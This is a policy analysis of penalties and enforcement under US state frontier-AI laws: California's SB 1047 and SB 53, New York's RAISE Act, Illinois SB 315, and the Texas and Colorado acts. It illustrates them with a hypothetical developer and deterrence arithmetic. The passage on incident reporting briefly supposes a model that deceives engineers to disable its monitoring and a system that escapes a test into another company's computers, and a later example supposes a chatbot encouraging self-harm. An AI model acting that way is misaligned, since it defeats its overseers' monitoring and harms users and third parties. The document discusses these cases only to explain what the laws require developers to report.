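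The replacement for the criminal penalty came from outside the bill. The California Legislature's enrolled version, the final text sent to the governor, contains no separate civil penalty for a developer that files a false statement of compliance. It would have let the attorney general sue over any violation, but a developer that broke its safety duties could have been fined only if the violation caused harm or an imminent danger. Auditors would have faced civil penalties for knowingly misrepresenting a developer's compliance, whether or not anyone was hurt. This would have made it easier to penalise an auditor for lying about a developer's safety tests than the developer's own officer for the same lie.

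Brookings thought that losing the perjury clause might not matter much because convictions are so rare. The clause probably would have sent few officers to prison. But it was also the bill's only sanction aimed personally at the officer who signed, and the threat of prosecution can make people check their facts even when prosecutions are rare. Without the clause, the officer's main reason to be careful was the company's own discipline, unless some other law applied.

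The amendments, which removed the perjury clause, did not end the opposition. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, a critical article in the newsletter From the New World, acknowledged that the bill had improved on criminal liability but argued that its fines could still bankrupt an individual or a small company. The Senate had first passed the bill 32 to 1. It approved the amended version 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, though many things besides the perjury clause could explain the change.

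### The civil penalties in the final bill

In the final bill, the largest civil penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for each violation after the first. Courts would have calculated that cost from average cloud-computing prices at the time of training, so a company that trained more cheaply on its own chips would have faced the same maximum as one that rented them. Earlier versions used the total non-labour cost of developing the model, which would usually have been higher.

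Suppose that the computing power for Larkfield's new model would have cost $400 million at market prices. The maximum is then:

First violation: 10% × $400 million = $40 million

Second violation: 30% × $400 million = $120 million

Together these come to $160 million, or 8% of Larkfield's annual revenue of $2 billion. The bill did not define a "subsequent" violation, so Larkfield could have argued that two failures in the same project counted as one, or that the second did not follow the first.

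For a model trained from scratch, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been at least about $10 million, because the bill covered such models only if their computing power cost more than $100 million. The bill covered a company that fine-tuned someone else's model only if it spent more than $10 million on computing power to do so. These thresholds address most of the concern about individuals and small companies, but not the concern about a well-funded startup that spends nearly all its money on training.

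Requiring harm made the penalties a much weaker deterrent. Suppose Larkfield saves $20 million by cancelling its outside tests. Under the July version, the attorney general could seek a penalty as soon as the cancellation came to light. With a 25% chance that the state would detect the cancellation and win its case, the expected cost of two violations was $40 million, twice the saving. Under the final version, the attorney general could seek a penalty only if the cancellation caused injury, death, property damage, theft or an imminent risk to the public. If the chance of that were 5% and the state then always won, the expected cost would be $8 million, and Larkfield would cancel the tests.

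The bill also let the attorney general recover damages, punitive damages and legal fees from Larkfield, but these, too, would mostly arise after somebody had been hurt.

Other violations had separate penalties. Operators of large computing clusters, who had to check the identity of customers able to train a covered model, faced penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations. Retaliation against whistleblowers carried the existing state Labor Code penalty. No penalty tied to training costs could apply to a violation before January 1, 2026.

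### Could the attorney general sue before anyone was hurt?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pushed for the harm requirement. In a July 23 letter to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, it asked legislators to hold companies responsible for causing catastrophes instead of enforcing the rules before any harm had occurred (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The company signalled that it could support the bill if legislators amended it, and Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account.

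Another argument for Anthropic's position, besides developers' greater knowledge of their models, is that safety methods were new. If the attorney general could fine a developer for choosing the wrong tests, developers might copy whatever the state seemed to favour and stop looking for better methods. A company that knows it will pay for a disaster has a reason to find out for itself what works.

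This reasoning is weakest for the disasters SB 1047 addressed, because a developer might be unable to pay for the damage and a penalty imposed after mass casualties comes too late for the victims. Brookings judged that the change "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill. Legislators could have compromised by keeping penalties before harm occurred for breaches that can be identified without expert judgement, such as failing to run a promised test or lying about it, and requiring harm before the state could penalise a developer's choice of methods.

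Brookings also wrote that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. The enrolled bill was less restrictive. A penalty did not require "critical" harm, so a single injury could be enough. More importantly, the harm requirement applied to penalties and not to injunctions.

The August amendments reversed what the attorney general could do before any harm occurred. In the July version, the state could seek a penalty at that stage, but a court could order changes to a model, or its shutdown or deletion, only after harm or in the face of an imminent risk. In the final version, the state could seek an injunction before any harm but could not collect a penalty. If the attorney general had learned of Larkfield's cancelled tests a week before launch, the July version would have allowed a penalty of up to $40 million for a first violation but no order to run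 the tests. Under the final version, the state could have asked a court to order the tests but could not have collected a penalty.

Getting that order would still have been difficult. Calvin explained that California courts grant injunctions only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury, a bar he called "high but reachable when truly necessary". A missing test does not by itself show that a model is dangerous, so the attorney general would probably have needed other evidence. The bill provided some ways to get it. It required developers to hand over their full safety protocols on request and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The amendments also moved the start of yearly independent audits from 2028 to 2026.

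### The veto

The Legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly to which models the bill regulated. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

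None of these objections concerned the size of the penalties, and Newsom wrote that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He also agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, which fits poorly with the decision to allow penalties only after harm or imminent danger. After the veto, he convened a working group to design a framework for regulating frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and Wiener introduced SB 53 the following year.

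## What do the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois punish?

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York and Illinois have since adopted laws based largely on its text. All three laws punish large AI developers for withholding information, misleading the public and breaking their own safety plans. None punishes developers for harm their models cause, and none creates a crime.

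The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gave New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, its present wording in March 2026. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The official text of SB 315 is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

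| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Who faces the main penalty | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same as California |
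| Failing to publish or send a required document | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Failing to report a critical safety incident | Violation after 15 days | Violation after 72 hours | Violation after 72 hours |
| Materially false or misleading statements | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Breaking its own safety plan | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Failing to have an independent audit | No such duty | No such duty | Violation |
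| State of mind | None specified, but a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt | The same | The same |
| Maximum per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Daily penalty | None | $1,000 for failing to file a disclosure statement or correct a false one | The same |

The attorney general must sue to collect the main penalty in each state. A state agency can impose the daily penalty itself after a hearing.

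### Who can face a penalty

The revenue test counts a developer's affiliates, so a small laboratory inside a rich corporate group can meet it. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* says only a few companies may currently meet both thresholds.

Smaller companies that train frontier models must also publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty in each statute applies only to large developers. If a company with $400 million in revenue hid a loss of control that killed someone, it would break the law in all three states but owe no penalty under the provisions in the table, although a state might use another law against it.

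The California Legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also acknowledged that their models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state might then need another law.

### What counts as a violation

The easiest violation to detect is failure to publish a required document. A large developer must publish its safety plan, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework". With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The statutes define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition is limited to three kinds of conduct by the model: giving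 expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public does not see these.

The statutes mention neither intent nor knowledge for missing documents and late reports, so a company that simply forgot is also liable. A court could impose a smaller penalty in that case, because the amount depends on the severity of the violation. All three laws have the same exemption for false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Both conditions must be met, so an executive who sincerely repeats a claim without any basis for it is not protected. This standard resembles negligence, which is much easier for the state to prove than the knowledge required for perjury.

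The deadline for reporting an incident depends on what the developer knows. California gives a developer 15 days after it discovers the incident. New York and Illinois give 72 hours, which can begin as soon as the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Suppose that on a Monday Larkfield's engineers find logs suggesting that a model deceived them in order to disable its monitoring, and that they take three weeks to confirm it. In California, Larkfield could argue that the 15 days began only with the confirmation. In New York and Illinois, the report could be due on Thursday of the first week.

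The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. If an AI system broke out of a test and into another company's computers, and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to report it unless the damage was enormous or the system had deceived the developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. According to the California Assembly's analysis, legislators narrowed some categories in earlier versions of SB 53 to incidents that actually cause harm.

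The duty that can cost a developer most is following its own safety plan. The plan must cover ten topics, including the capabilities the company treats as dangerous, its use of outside testers and its protection of unreleased models. The statutes do not specify which capabilities are too dangerous or which tests are good enough. New York requires slightly more, because its plans must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while plans in California and Illinois need only describe how it "approaches" each one.

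A company can also change its plan, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Larkfield could therefore have dropped its promise of outside testing before cancelling the tests. The state might argue that the old promise binds the company until it publishes the new plan, and the statutes don't settle this. Either way, Larkfield would have had to publish the change within 30 days, which it avoided by cancelling the tests quietly.

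### Why the laws punish broken promises

SB 53 dropped the harm requirement in the final version of SB 1047, but it allows penalties only for breaching disclosure duties or the company's own plan. Dropping the harm requirement makes enforcement easier. To penalise Larkfield for skipping promised tests, the state needs only the plan and evidence that the tests never took place.

Another reason, according to California's findings, is that the major developers already write and publish safety plans voluntarily, but not all of them report consistently enough to protect the public. The law therefore makes an existing practice compulsory. Legislators also cited "sound principles" from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had commissioned from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models after the veto.

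The strongest argument for this approach is that regulators don't know enough to write better rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. If a statute had listed approved safety tests in 2025, some might already be obsolete. Company plans can change with the technology, and publication lets outsiders compare them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus around published safety plans that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

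The three statutes leave liability for harm to other laws. Each provides that its duties are in addition to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies. New York's RAISE Act also lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, so it does not help either side in a lawsuit over an accident.

But before an accident happens, this approach can leave a dangerous release unpunished. Suppose that Larkfield's plan promises to test whether each model can help make a biological weapon, and to "consider" the results. The test shows that a new model can. Larkfield publishes the result and releases the model anyway. It has kept its promise and told the truth, so it has probably not violated any of the three laws. Supporters of this approach can reply that few companies would do this, since customers, journalists and future plaintiffs would all read the report. That is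 plausible for a company whose main customers are hospitals, but less so for one whose customers mostly want the most capable model.

Wiener softened SB 53 after technology lobbyists complained about its constraints, according to the San Francisco Public Press. An earlier version analysed by the California Assembly would have required independent audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final version has no audit requirement. Illinois has now adopted one that starts in 2028.

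### Who asked New York to cut its penalties?

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also prohibited companies from releasing a model that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Under that rule, Larkfield could not have defended the release in the last example by pointing to its honest report.

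Governor Kathy Hochul asked for the cut in December 2025, when she sent legislators a version that replaced their text with language almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Her version capped penalties at $1 million for any violation, The American Prospect reported. City & State (2025) described an initial stalemate in which she treated this as her best offer.

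Governor Hochul and the legislature eventually agreed on penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, so the higher figure for repeat violations seems to have been a concession to the legislature. The New York Law Journal (2025) wrote that the governor "pressed substantially downward on penalties" but that efforts to extend the 72-hour deadline to as many as 15 days failed.

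The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, an announcement by the bill's sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, says that the law "increases fines" to $3 million for repeat violations. That is more than California's fine, but a tenth of the amount he and his colleagues had passed six months earlier.

Technology companies had pressed for weaker rules throughout. Industry groups such as NetChoice lobbied against the bill in the legislature and lost, and by November technology groups were urging Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, had contrasted the bill's "significantly heavier penalties" with California's. The American Prospect reported that the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months,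 and the trade group Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Leading the Future, a political action committee with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, campaigned on the bill and donated to Hochul's re-election, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, blamed pressure from Big Tech for the rewrite, Fox News reported. The evidence for this is circumstantial. Hochul proposed roughly what the industry wanted, but a governor who only wanted New York to match California would have proposed the same thing. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the final law, saying that alignment with California would reduce "patchwork policy". Consistency would explain why the cap for a first violation is exactly California's, but it would not justify the figure itself, which California had cut from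 $10 million.

The amendment also changed which companies the law covers, replacing a definition based on computing with the $500 million revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's main penalties now apply only to companies above that threshold and are a tenth of what they were.

### How large are the caps?

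A company that barely qualifies as large has $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI is at the other end of the range. Citing unnamed sources, Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) that OpenAI's revenue was running at close to $70 billion a year in late September. The figure is uncertain, but half that revenue would lead to much the same conclusion.

| Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million | Time to earn it | Share of $70 billion | Time to earn it |
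|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (first violation, all three states) | 0.2% | 17.5 hours | 0.0014% | 7.5 minutes |
| $3 million (later violations, New York and Illinois) | 0.6% | 2.2 days | 0.0043% | 23 minutes |
| $10 million (first violation, original RAISE Act) | 2% | 7.3 days | 0.014% | 75 minutes |
| $30 million (later violations, original RAISE Act) | 6% | 22 days | 0.043% | 3.8 hours |

For somebody who earns $70,000 a year, a penalty proportional to OpenAI's would be $1 for a first violation and $3 for each later one. The original New York penalties would have been $10 and $30. The cut mattered to a company near the threshold, but even the original caps were small for the largest developers.

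The three states can each penalise the same conduct. Suppose that in 2028, when all the main duties are in force, Larkfield cancels its promised tests and publishes a false statement that it carried them out. If its model is available in all three states, the maximum penalties are:

California: $1 million + $1 million = $2 million

New York: $1 million + $3 million = $4 million

Illinois: $1 million + $3 million = $4 million

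The three states' penalties total $10 million, half of the $20 million that Larkfield saves. If each state has a 25% chance of finding out and winning, the expected cost is $2.5 million. Under its original penalties, New York alone could have sought $40 million, for an expected cost of $10 million. That would still not have deterred Larkfield, but it is four times the current expected cost from all three states combined.

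These sums assume that a court counts two violations in each state. None of the three states has a rule for counting violations, and New York and Illinois do not say what makes one "subsequent". An attorney general might argue that each cancelled test, or each model released without one, is a separate violation. Penalties would reach 1% of OpenAI's revenue, or $700 million, only with 700 violations in California or 234 in New York. Courts seem unlikely to find that many in a single decision to skip some tests.

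### Are the caps too small?

Critics can point out that the caps do not depend on what a company gained by breaking the law or how much it can pay, so a flat cap matters less as the industry grows. Judges may also impose less than the maximum. A company that makes specific promises risks more penalties than one whose plan is too vague to violate. New York reduces this problem a little by requiring detail. Illinois's audits may also help, since an auditor must describe material deviations from the law's requirements.

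The main reply is that the duties are cheap to meet. For some violations the gain is small and punishment is almost certain, so even a small penalty can deter them. Suppose writing a transparency report costs Larkfield $300,000. Anyone can see if the report is missing from its website, so the chance of punishment might be 90%. A penalty of about $333,000 ($300,000 divided by 0.9) would be enough, a third of the cap. Similarly, the $1,000 daily penalty adds up to only $365,000 a year, but the disclosure statement it enforces contains little more than the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact details. New York and Illinois also require large developers to pay a share of the cost of administering the law, and those that don't can owe the missing amount again as a penalty.

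This reply fails for the violations that matter most for safety. Skipping tests can save a company millions of dollars, and outsiders may never find out. Hiding an incident can spare a developer bad publicity and lawsuits that could easily cost it more than $1 million. If disclosure would cost Larkfield $30 million in lost contracts and there is a 30% chance that the incident will come out anyway, a $1 million penalty adds only $300,000 to the expected cost of hiding it.

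So the penalty caps have to work together with other pressures. The law firm Steptoe lists the loss of goodwill among AI users as a risk of non-compliance, alongside the penalty. Employees who report violations have legal protection in California and Illinois. A finding that a developer broke its own plan would also help anyone who later sued it for negligence. Even if the penalty is small, a state lawsuit makes the violation public.

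There is some evidence that developers can accept the arrangement. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which passed the House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against, according to the Daily Herald. The bill included annual audits and penalties of up to $3 million. But companies might support a law either because its duties are reasonable or because its penalties are too small to worry about.

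The three laws also overlap heavily, which helps developers. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center describes what "appears to be an intentionally coordinated set" of laws that forms a coherent regime, and compares it to the European Union's AI Act, which has much larger fines. One safety plan can probably satisfy all three states if it is detailed enough for New York. This lowers the cost of compliance and strengthens the argument that modest penalties are enough for the routine duties.

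The caps seem high enough to make companies publish documents but too low to make them keep expensive promises. Legislators could fix this without raising every cap, for example by setting a higher maximum for concealing an incident or knowingly breaking a safety plan, or by tying the penalty to the money the company saved. A higher cap for knowing violations would also do little to worry honest developers.

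### Investment and compliance in California since January 2026

The most visible investment figures from 2026 suggest that SB 53 did not seriously frighten investors. OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, was seeking at least $30 billion in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Alphabet and Meta, both Californian, planned with Microsoft and Amazon to spend a combined $725 billion or so on capital projects that year, a 77% increase, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

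These figures rule out a collapse in investment, which a $1 million penalty was unlikely to cause, but they do not rule out a smaller effect. If the law had reduced the planned $725 billion by 1%, more than $7 billion would have been lost, but the loss would not be visible in a total that grew by more than $300 billion. The total also covers spending around the world, much of it on data centres that have little to do with SB 53. To measure the law's effect, a researcher would need to know what companies would have spent without it, and there is no obvious comparison group. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not mention where the company is based, so a developer could not expect to escape the law by moving its offices to Texas. Continued investment in California is therefore weak evidence of what investors think of the law.

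Some chilling effects, such as vaguer safety plans and delayed releases, would not appear in investment figures. A startup approaching $500 million in revenue might avoid training a larger model. So few companies are above the threshold that one company's unusual decision could dominate any statistical comparison. Developers may also have expected the federal government to block the law. If so, their reaction so far would understate the effect of a law they thought was permanent.

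Events in 2026 also provide little evidence about stricter laws. Theory predicts that a small penalty with an exemption for honest mistakes will have very little chilling effect. Calm among investors is consistent with that prediction, but it is almost no evidence about the effects of a $100 million penalty or a prison sentence. The claim that SB 53 works calls for similar caution. Developers were already publishing safety plans before it took effect, so the plans that exist in 2026 do not show that the penalty caused anyone to write one.

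A more informative test would compare what developers promised before and after January 2026. If their plans became less specific once the attorney general could enforce them, that would be evidence that the threat of enforcement discourages detailed promises. If the plans became more specific, the law might be improving disclosure, although competition and public pressure could have the same effect.

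Much of the information about compliance is confidential. Anyone can check whether a company has published a plan, but California exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblower reports from its public records law. Starting in January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual totals of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

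## What powers do state attorneys general have over AI developers?

The penalties in the three frontier laws depend on an attorney general learning of a violation, gathering evidence and deciding that the case is worth bringing. Attorneys general also enforce other state AI laws and general consumer protection statutes, which apply to AI companies too. So far, they have mostly relied on the consumer protection statutes in cases over harm from AI, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

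### From a complaint to a court order

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*), in force since January 2026, prohibits a short list of intentional harms and sets out each step of enforcement. The attorney general must run a website where consumers can complain about these harms. A single complaint allows the attorney general to issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that doesn't need a judge's prior approval.

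Suppose a parent complains that Larkfield's chatbot encouraged her son to harm himself. The attorney general can demand descriptions of the chatbot's purpose, training data, known limitations and safeguards, along with any other documents reasonably necessary to the investigation. Ferraro and Saber (2025) point out in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* that the parent does not have to swear to the complaint and the attorney general does not need reasonable suspicion. They expect the law to lead to many companies being reviewed but few punished.

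If the attorney general concludes that Larkfield broke the law, the office must tell the company which provisions it violated and wait 60 days before suing. Larkfield can end the matter in that time by fixing the problem, documenting the fix and changing its internal policies to prevent another violation. Otherwise the attorney general can sue for a penalty, an injunction and the cost of the investigation.

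Attorneys general can also settle with a company, usually for money and promises about future conduct. In September 2026, 43 attorneys general settled with the laboratory company Labcorp over a 2019 data breach at one of its debt collectors, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). Labcorp agreed to pay about $2.3 million, or roughly $53,000 per state. It also agreed to strengthen its security programme and have an outside assessor examine how it manages vendor risks, which probably matters more to a large company than the money.

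If a Texas case goes to judgment, the penalty falls into one of three bands:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the court considers curable, or for each breach of a company's written statement that it has fixed a problem
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that the court considers uncurable
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues.

The daily penalty could be the largest. At $40,000 a day, it reaches SB 53's $1 million maximum after 25 days and $14.6 million after a year. But the attorney general would first have to prove that Larkfield intended the chatbot to encourage self-harm, and a failure to test it would not prove that.

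### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The 2024 act would have required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, for example in hiring or lending. They would also have had to assess their systems every year and notify the attorney general of any discrimination they found, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Governor Jared Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

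The replacement passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). From January 2027, a company that uses automated technology to materially influence important decisions about people must tell them so. If the outcome is bad for the person, the company must explain the technology's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review. Developers must provide documentation of their systems' intended uses and known limitations to the companies that use them.

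This makes the attorney general's job easier, because proving that a company sent no notice is much simpler than proving that it took too little care. The clearer duties should also reduce over-compliance. But a company that sends every notice on time can no longer violate this law by using a carelessly designed system, although it may still violate Colorado's separate anti-discrimination laws.

| | Texas | Colorado's 2026 act | California's SB 53 |
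|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue over a violation? | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Time to fix a violation first | 60 days | 60 days until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible | None |
| Exception for knowing or repeated violations | No | Yes | Not applicable |
| Protection for careful companies | A defence for those that find their own violations | None | An exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith |
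| Maximum penalty | $12,000 or $200,000 per violation, and $40,000 a day | $20,000 per violation | $1 million per violation |
| Injunction | Yes | Yes, through the state's consumer protection act | Not in the statute itself |

### Should anyone else be able to sue?

All three statutes leave enforcement to the attorney general, though SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation. EPIC, a privacy group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that individual Coloradans cannot sue companies for violating their rights under the act.

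Suppose a Denver employer uses software to rank job applicants and tells none of them. A rejected applicant cannot sue over the missing notice. She can still sue for discrimination under existing law, which the act leaves in place, but without the notice she may never learn that software ranked her. She can also complain to the attorney general, who can decline to act.

In the deterrence formula, a private right of action raises the probability of punishment, because the people a company has wronged can sue it, as well as the attorney general. This matters most for violations that an attorney general considers unimportant, which might otherwise almost never be punished. But private lawyers can also profit from technical breaches that hurt nobody, especially if the statute sets a fixed sum for each one. A company facing thousands of such claims might settle even if it had a good defence. So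 a private right is easier to justify for a clear duty, such as sending a notice, than for a vague one, such as taking reasonable care.

### Time to fix a violation

A cure period protects companies that misunderstood the law, because they learn how the attorney general interprets it before they owe a penalty. Companies therefore have much less reason to over-comply with a vague rule.

However, it can make deliberate violations profitable. Suppose Larkfield's cancelled tests fell under a law with a cure period like Texas's. Running the tests costs $20 million. If Larkfield skips them, there is a 25% chance that the attorney general finds out, in which case Larkfield runs them late for the same $20 million and owes no penalty. The expected cost of skipping them is therefore $5 million. It would still be $5 million if the maximum penalty were $1 billion, because a company that cures in time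 pays no penalty.

Colorado deals with this problem better than Texas. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lets the attorney general skip the cure period for a company that knowingly or repeatedly broke the law. Larkfield's managers cancelled the tests on purpose, so they could not count on a cure period, although the attorney general would have to show that they knew.

Texas makes no such exception, so its attorney general cannot sue during the 60 days even if the violation cannot be fixed or people urgently need a court order. The penalty for a false cure is also weak, since a company that breaks its written promise owes at most $12,000 per breach unless the court adds the daily penalty.

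### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company that follows a recognised standard. Texas's safe harbour refers to a risk-management profile for generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Ferraro and Saber treat substantial compliance with the profile, or a similar framework, as a defence in itself. The statute seems narrower, because it protects a defendant that both complies with such a framework and discovers its violation through an internal review. It also protects a defendant that discovers a violation through user feedback or its own testing, with no mention of NIST.

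It makes sense to protect companies that look for their own mistakes, because if test results could only be used against Larkfield, its lawyers might advise it to test less. But the Texas defence does not require the company to fix what it finds. Read literally, it would let Larkfield discover through testing that its system violates the act, leave the system running and escape liability. A court might reject that reading, but the legislature could have avoided the question by adding a duty to correct the problem.

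Safe harbours also turn a vague duty into a checklist, which helps companies that want certainty. But companies may complete the paperwork without becoming safer. As with Shavell's insurers, an attorney general can easily check that a company has a risk-management policy but will struggle to find out whether its engineers follow it. Colorado's 2026 act gives companies less assurance, since complying with it does not excuse a violation of any other law.

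### Injunctions

An injunction can deter a company that would be willing to pay the penalty. In the earlier example, $15 million of the $20 million that Larkfield saved by cancelling its tests came from launching ahead of a rival. If a court blocked the launch until the tests were complete, Larkfield would lose that $15 million, which is far more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million.

SB 53 does not provide for injunctions, but California's attorney general could probably seek one under the Unfair Competition Law, the state's general statute against unlawful business practices. Texas law allows an injunction against further violations. It forbids penalties over an undeployed system, but that restriction does not mention injunctions, so the attorney general might be able to stop a prohibited system before its release.

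A mistaken injunction can do more damage than a mistaken fine because it also deprives customers of a useful product. The main protection against such mistakes is that the attorney general has to persuade a judge. That requirement also limits deterrence, since a judge may be reluctant to halt a release because of a missed test.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

For the most serious violations, the attorney general usually depends on the company or its employees for evidence. A developer that reports a critical safety incident may give the state initial evidence for a case against it, but failing to report is a separate violation, and someone else may disclose the incident anyway.

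Whistleblowers can reduce the benefit of hiding an incident even when penalties are small. In the earlier example, an incident would cost Larkfield $30 million in lost contracts if it became public. With a 30% chance of exposure, hiding it saves Larkfield $21 million on average, less $300,000 in expected penalties. If a whistleblower law raises the chance of exposure to 60%, hiding it saves only $12 million, less $600,000 in expected penalties. The net benefit falls by $9.3 million, of which $9 million comes from lost contracts and $300,000 from penalties.

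SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report evidence of a violation, or of a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

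These protections would not cover an engineer on Larkfield's billing team who learned about the cancelled tests, although California's general whistleblower law might. An employee who sues successfully under SB 53 can obtain an injunction and legal fees, but the statute offers informants no reward. Some federal programmes pay informants a share of the penalty, but doing so here would not help much. Even 30% of a $1 million penalty is $300,000, which may be less than a senior safety engineer would lose by becoming unemployable at other AI companies.

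In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published an alert urging people who work at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential website. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection like California's, so workers who report must rely on the state's general labour law for protection.

The RAISE Act was also more than three months from taking effect. According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, James could meanwhile use New York's SHIELD Act, which covers data security, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows civil claims over hacking. The alert could therefore produce cases about conduct the RAISE Act does not cover. The article also warns companies that some complaints may not be well-founded, and sorting through these takes staff.

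### New York's AI unit

On November 17, James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to do this work. Legal 500 says it appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and the state's other AI laws, including its rules on companion chatbots, and will develop policy proposals. It will also provide technical expertise to investigations elsewhere in the office, so AI evidence could feature in cases that don't involve AI laws, as Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) notes.

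The unit was still hiring lawyers in late November, and it will not receive incident reports directly. A separate office in the Department of Financial Services registers large developers and oversees their reports, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). California also separates reporting from enforcement. This may make developers more willing to report, but the reports only help enforcement if the office that reads them recognises a violation and passes it on.

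### How much discretion should an attorney general have?

The first argument for giving attorneys general wide discretion is speed, since they can apply a consumer protection statute to a new product without waiting for a legislature. In October 2026, eight of them filed coordinated suits against OpenAI on the same day. *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites these suits as evidence of a new willingness to act quickly. However, cases can still take years to resolve, as with the Labcorp settlement, which came seven years after the breach.

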